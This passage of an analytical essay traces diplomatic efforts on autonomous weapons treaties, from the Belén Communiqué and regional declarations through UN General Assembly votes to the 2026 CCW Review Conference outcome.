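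The states also recalled their part in the GGE, the draft protocol and a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022. They mentioned the 2014 proclamation of Latin America and the Caribbean as a Zone of Peace. Four undertakings follow:

1. To "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would contain both prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons.
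2. To take an active part in developing common positions that would advance those negotiations.
3. To strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia.
4. To continue discussions among themselves, with a view to recommendations they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

The first undertaking is weaker than headlines about the conference suggested. The states promised to work together to promote negotiations, not to start them, and they set no deadline. They also did not define autonomous weapons or say which ones to prohibit. Some of the 33 states wanted to ban systems that target people, but the communiqué is not evidence that all of them did, although UNA-UK thought its mention of prohibitions suggested this. The omissions probably helped win broad support, since a detailed text would have reopened the differences between Brazil, Mexico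 and the sponsors of the draft protocol.

The fourth undertaking was a real change, although the states did not choose a forum either. NAM, to which many of them belong, had asked for a treaty under the CCW. The states now allowed for work elsewhere, and at the conference Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the idea of action in bodies such as the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

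### Why the Caribbean mattered

Many Caribbean states have not joined the CCW, so they have no part in its decisions. The campaigning organisation Article 36, in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), said that the communiqué brought in Caribbean states that were not represented in the CCW. This is true of much of the region, though not of Cuba and Jamaica, which are parties.

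Fourteen members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) each have one vote in the General Assembly, as do the United States and Russia. Their support therefore mattered little under the consensus rule but a good deal in any forum that votes. They also had little reason to share NAM's attachment to a convention they had never joined.

### How much a political text can do

Article 36 conceded that the communiqué set no specific roadmap. It valued the communiqué for setting a clear common goal, for giving other regions a model to follow, and above all for making it normal to work on the subject outside the CCW. The last point seems the strongest, because working outside Geneva was mostly something campaigners recommended until a whole region did it in February 2023. The same governments could still negotiate in the CCW.

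Much of the region had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons for years before the Belén Communiqué. Most signatories gave up little by agreeing to seek one, because few of them were likely to build such weapons soon.

A communiqué also needs no parliamentary ratification and does not legally bind governments, so they can easily change their positions later, as Argentina did. In views that the United Nations (2024) published, Argentina still supported prohibitions and regulations, but it called the CCW the appropriate forum and wanted political declarations and codes of conduct as well as binding rules. Argentina and Nicaragua did not always vote with the rest of the region on the General Assembly's later resolutions.

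Still, the text had some effect beyond the region. On 25 March 2023 the heads of state and government of 22 Ibero-American countries adopted a communiqué that repeated most of it. The countries included Portugal, Andorra and Spain, whose delegate had thought even a moratorium premature in 2014. The communiqué also mentioned the responsibility of non-state armed groups and the human rights of victims. The English version circulated by the UN calls for "urgent negotiation", but the Spanish text, the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), omits "urgent".

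That November, Costa Rica delivered a joint statement in the CCW for those of the two communiqués' 36 signatories that were parties to the convention, according to *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023). The statement described a CCW protocol as "one way" to reach a binding instrument. The sponsors of Draft Protocol VI, by then known as the Group of 15, continued to support a CCW protocol.

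### The Caribbean and West African texts

CARICOM's agency for crime and security held its own conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, in partnership with the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Fifteen Caribbean states supported the declaration of 6 September 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

The CARICOM declaration is more specific than the Belén text. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes the states as agreeing to collaborate on efforts to negotiate an instrument that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibitions would cover "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control, and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The states thus backed a ban on anti-personnel systems, which the sponsors of Draft Protocol VI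 had left out.

The declaration also reflects Caribbean states' concerns about criminals and terrorists obtaining the weapons, and about the weapons' effects on policing and border security. These subjects do not fit easily in a convention on the conduct of war. The states encouraged work in the General Assembly "and other inclusive multilateral forums".

Sierra Leone hosted a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown in April 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), the resulting Freetown Communiqué recognised the need to strengthen existing law with a new legally binding instrument. The institute campaigns for a treaty, so it had reason to report the strongest wording available. Recognising a need is milder than promising to promote urgent negotiations, but for West Africa the communiqué went further than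 the African Group's statements in Geneva, where few of the region's governments had spoken for themselves.

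## Why did the push move to the General Assembly, and what came of it?

By 2022 the supporters of a treaty outnumbered its opponents in Geneva, but under the consensus rule a majority could not adopt one. The General Assembly decides by vote, and each of the 193 UN members has one vote, whether or not it has joined the CCW. Members vote on a disarmament text first in the First Committee and then, usually a few weeks later, in the full Assembly.

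However, the Assembly's disarmament resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly can ask for a report, put a subject on its agenda, or convene talks on a treaty that would bind only the states that joined it. It can also adopt a treaty when negotiations elsewhere are blocked. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from agreeing on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. Governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons had this precedent, but they used the Assembly much more cautiously.

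### From a joint statement to a first resolution

In October 2022 Austria read out a joint statement in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. They favoured internationally agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons, wording that a government could support without committing itself to a treaty. A joint statement needs no vote, so it was an easy way to find out how much support there was.

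Austria then led the drafting of a resolution, which the First Committee adopted on 1 November 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), states prepared the text through consultations in Geneva and New York. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 78/241. The text stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and asked the Secretary-General for a report on how to do so, including the views of governments, international organisations, the ICRC, researchers, industry and campaigners. The Assembly also put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year.

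The resolution did not call for negotiations, which disappointed the campaign. Weeks earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for new law, and Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

### The New York consultations

In resolution 79/62 of December 2024, the Assembly scheduled two days of informal consultations in New York for 2025. Every UN member and observer, the ICRC and civil society could attend. Participants were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including points that the GGE had not examined in detail. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives ethics and human rights as examples. The resolution also required the consultations to support the GGE's work, so they could not become a rival negotiation.

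The campaign complained that a few heavily armed states, which it did not name, had narrowed the resolution. It concluded that states needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". But the Assembly is already such a forum, and no single state could have blocked a stronger draft there. The sponsors presumably gave way because they wanted a large majority and did not want to endanger the talks in Geneva.

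Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The consultations were open to every government, but attendance was only about half the UN's membership and barely above the 94 states that attended the CCW's meeting in 2016.

### Resolution 80/57 and the return to Geneva

The Assembly came closest to calling for negotiations in resolution 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025. Supporters had turned to the Assembly to get around the CCW, but the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It set no date for negotiations and did not say that the result should be binding. It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but scheduled no more consultations in New York.

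Two changes of wording suggest that the sponsors were cautious. Their draft of 14 October listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, but the adopted text omits it. Courts use that law to try individuals for war crimes, so the omission bears on the African Group's fear that nobody would be held accountable for what the weapons did, although the Assembly still stressed human responsibility and accountability. The 2025 resolution also noted Guterres's calls to "commence" negotiations on a treaty, whereas the 2024 one had noted his calls to "urgently conclude" them.

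None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations.

### Which developing states sponsored the resolutions

Austria had 42 co-sponsors for its text in 2023, 26 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. Eleven developing states co-sponsored every year: seven from Latin America and the Caribbean (Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, and Trinidad and Tobago), plus Kiribati, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. Brazil joined in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela in 2025. Cuba and Venezuela may have found the 2025 text easier to sponsor because it directed the work to the CCW, where NAM had asked for a treaty to be negotiated.

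Few African governments sponsored the resolutions, just as few had appeared on the speakers' lists in Geneva. The only African sponsors besides Sierra Leone were Cabo Verde (2023 and 2025) and Malawi (2024). Neither South Africa, which had read out the African Group's call for a ban in 2018, nor Pakistan sponsored any of the resolutions.

### How states voted

The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining.

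| Resolution | First Committee | Full General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8, 1 November | 152–4–11, 22 December |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13, 5 November | 166–3–15, 2 December |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8, 6 November | 164–6–7, 1 December |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because some delegations miss any given vote. For instance, the number in favour fell by 12 between the two votes of 2023, while the combined number against or abstaining rose by only two.

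The First Committee's separate vote in 2025 on the paragraph about future negotiations is a better measure of support for a treaty than the majorities for whole resolutions, because the resolutions asked for so little. The UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records 135 states in favour, 5 against and 13 abstaining, a large majority for a text that at least mentions negotiations. Eight states that supported the resolution as a whole abstained on this paragraph: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea.

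India moved the furthest. It voted against the first resolution in 2023 but not against the second in 2024, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. In November 2025 it voted for the third in the First Committee. It abstained on the paragraph about negotiations and on the one encouraging further exchanges, but voted for the passage that noted Guterres's calls for a binding treaty. India seems willing to let others call for a treaty as long as it does not have to endorse a step towards one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the states that voted against or abstained in the Assembly vote on 1 December. India is not among them, so it very probably voted in favour, as it had in the committee three weeks earlier, though it may not have voted.

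Mali also opposed the 2023 resolution and supported the 2025 one in the First Committee. Its military government depends on Russian forces, which may explain the first vote but not the second. Neither Mali nor India is listed as voting against or abstaining in the Assembly.

Argentina had sponsored Draft Protocol VI and joined the Belén Communiqué, but in 2025 it voted against the paragraph on negotiations and abstained on the whole resolution, both in the committee and in the Assembly. President Javier Milei had taken office in December 2023, and Argentina's votes on other disarmament texts in 2025 suggest a general change of policy. On the day of the Assembly vote in December 2025, it also joined Israel and the United States in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

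Nicaragua, which first called for a ban in 2016, abstained both times on the 2025 resolution but voted for the paragraph on negotiations. Its abstentions are therefore weak evidence that it no longer wanted a treaty.

Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in the Assembly. Burundi had abstained in the committee, and the United States had not opposed either of the earlier resolutions. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Six of these 13 states belong to NAM (Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Saudi Arabia), although NAM had told the First Committee that October that there was an "urgent need" for a binding instrument.

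### The rolling text and the states ready to negotiate

Meanwhile, the GGE in Geneva was working on the rolling text under its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a November 2024 version of the text and updates from March 2025.

The text deals with human responsibility and compliance with humanitarian law. Its main standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Brazil said in a 2025 working paper for the CCW that this standard was gaining broad support. NAM, the African Group and the Belén states had asked for "meaningful human control" instead. The United States has long preferred the word "judgement", and "context-appropriate" allows the required degree of control to vary with the weapon and the situation. This wording makes agreement easier, but it also makes it easier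 for a military power to argue that its own system complies.

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that these states were ready to begin. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. Brazil had drafted it with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland.

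Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, which brought the total to 46 according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted that month lists 44, because Malawi and Samoa are missing from it:

- **Latin America (12):** Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay
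- **Africa (5):** Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone
- **Asia and the Pacific (6):** Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Nauru, Pakistan, Palestine and Thailand
- **Europe and New Zealand (21):** Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Montenegro, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland

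The largest group is European, whereas in 2018 the campaign counted two European states among the 26 in favour of a ban. France and Germany, which had once proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty, were now on the list. Both have large arms industries, so opponents could no longer present the demand as coming only from states with nothing to give up. But these governments were saying that they would negotiate an instrument, which is less than asking for a ban.

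Some long-standing supporters of new law, including Cuba, the Philippines and South Africa, are absent, so the paper is not a full count of the states that wanted a treaty.

Its sponsors had little chance to press the point in Geneva. They submitted it to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates for 2026.

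Even so, support for negotiations kept growing. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties.

### An agreed text in September 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, and its chair wanted agreement on a non-binding text before then. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the chair considered progress urgent. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also told delegations that he did not plan to include recommendations in the report, because the Review Conference should decide what came next. That probably made consensus easier to reach, since the dispute over a treaty could wait until November.

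The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair later told the conference's preparatory committee (transcript in United Nations, 2026). An AFP report published by Geo News described the result as a text defining autonomous weapons and a first step towards possible treaty talks. The agreed description was valuable because delegations had spent 12 years arguing over what counted as an autonomous weapon, but it required concessions. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down and blames those two countries.

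In October the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. The resolution received 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), seven more than in the committee the year before.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

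Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Pakistan told the conference on the Tuesday that this decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporting states. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates their support, since JURIST describes the count as including states that were open to negotiating an instrument.

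The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued, much as Britain had in 2013, that humanitarian law already governed the weapons. It also raised procedural objections.

Løvold describes how the proposal shrank in closed meetings. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates tried a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had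 replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Part of this account rests on what delegates told Løvold in the corridors, but the outcome is consistent with it. The GGE is to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russia, whereas JURIST also blames the United States. Both reports seem right about different stages, since Russia and the United States weakened the proposal together during the week and Russia made the last objections.

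Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thöni has a point, because the GGE's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and it must now write the instrument. But the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, which NAM had demanded since 2018, and the GGE must again decide by consensus.
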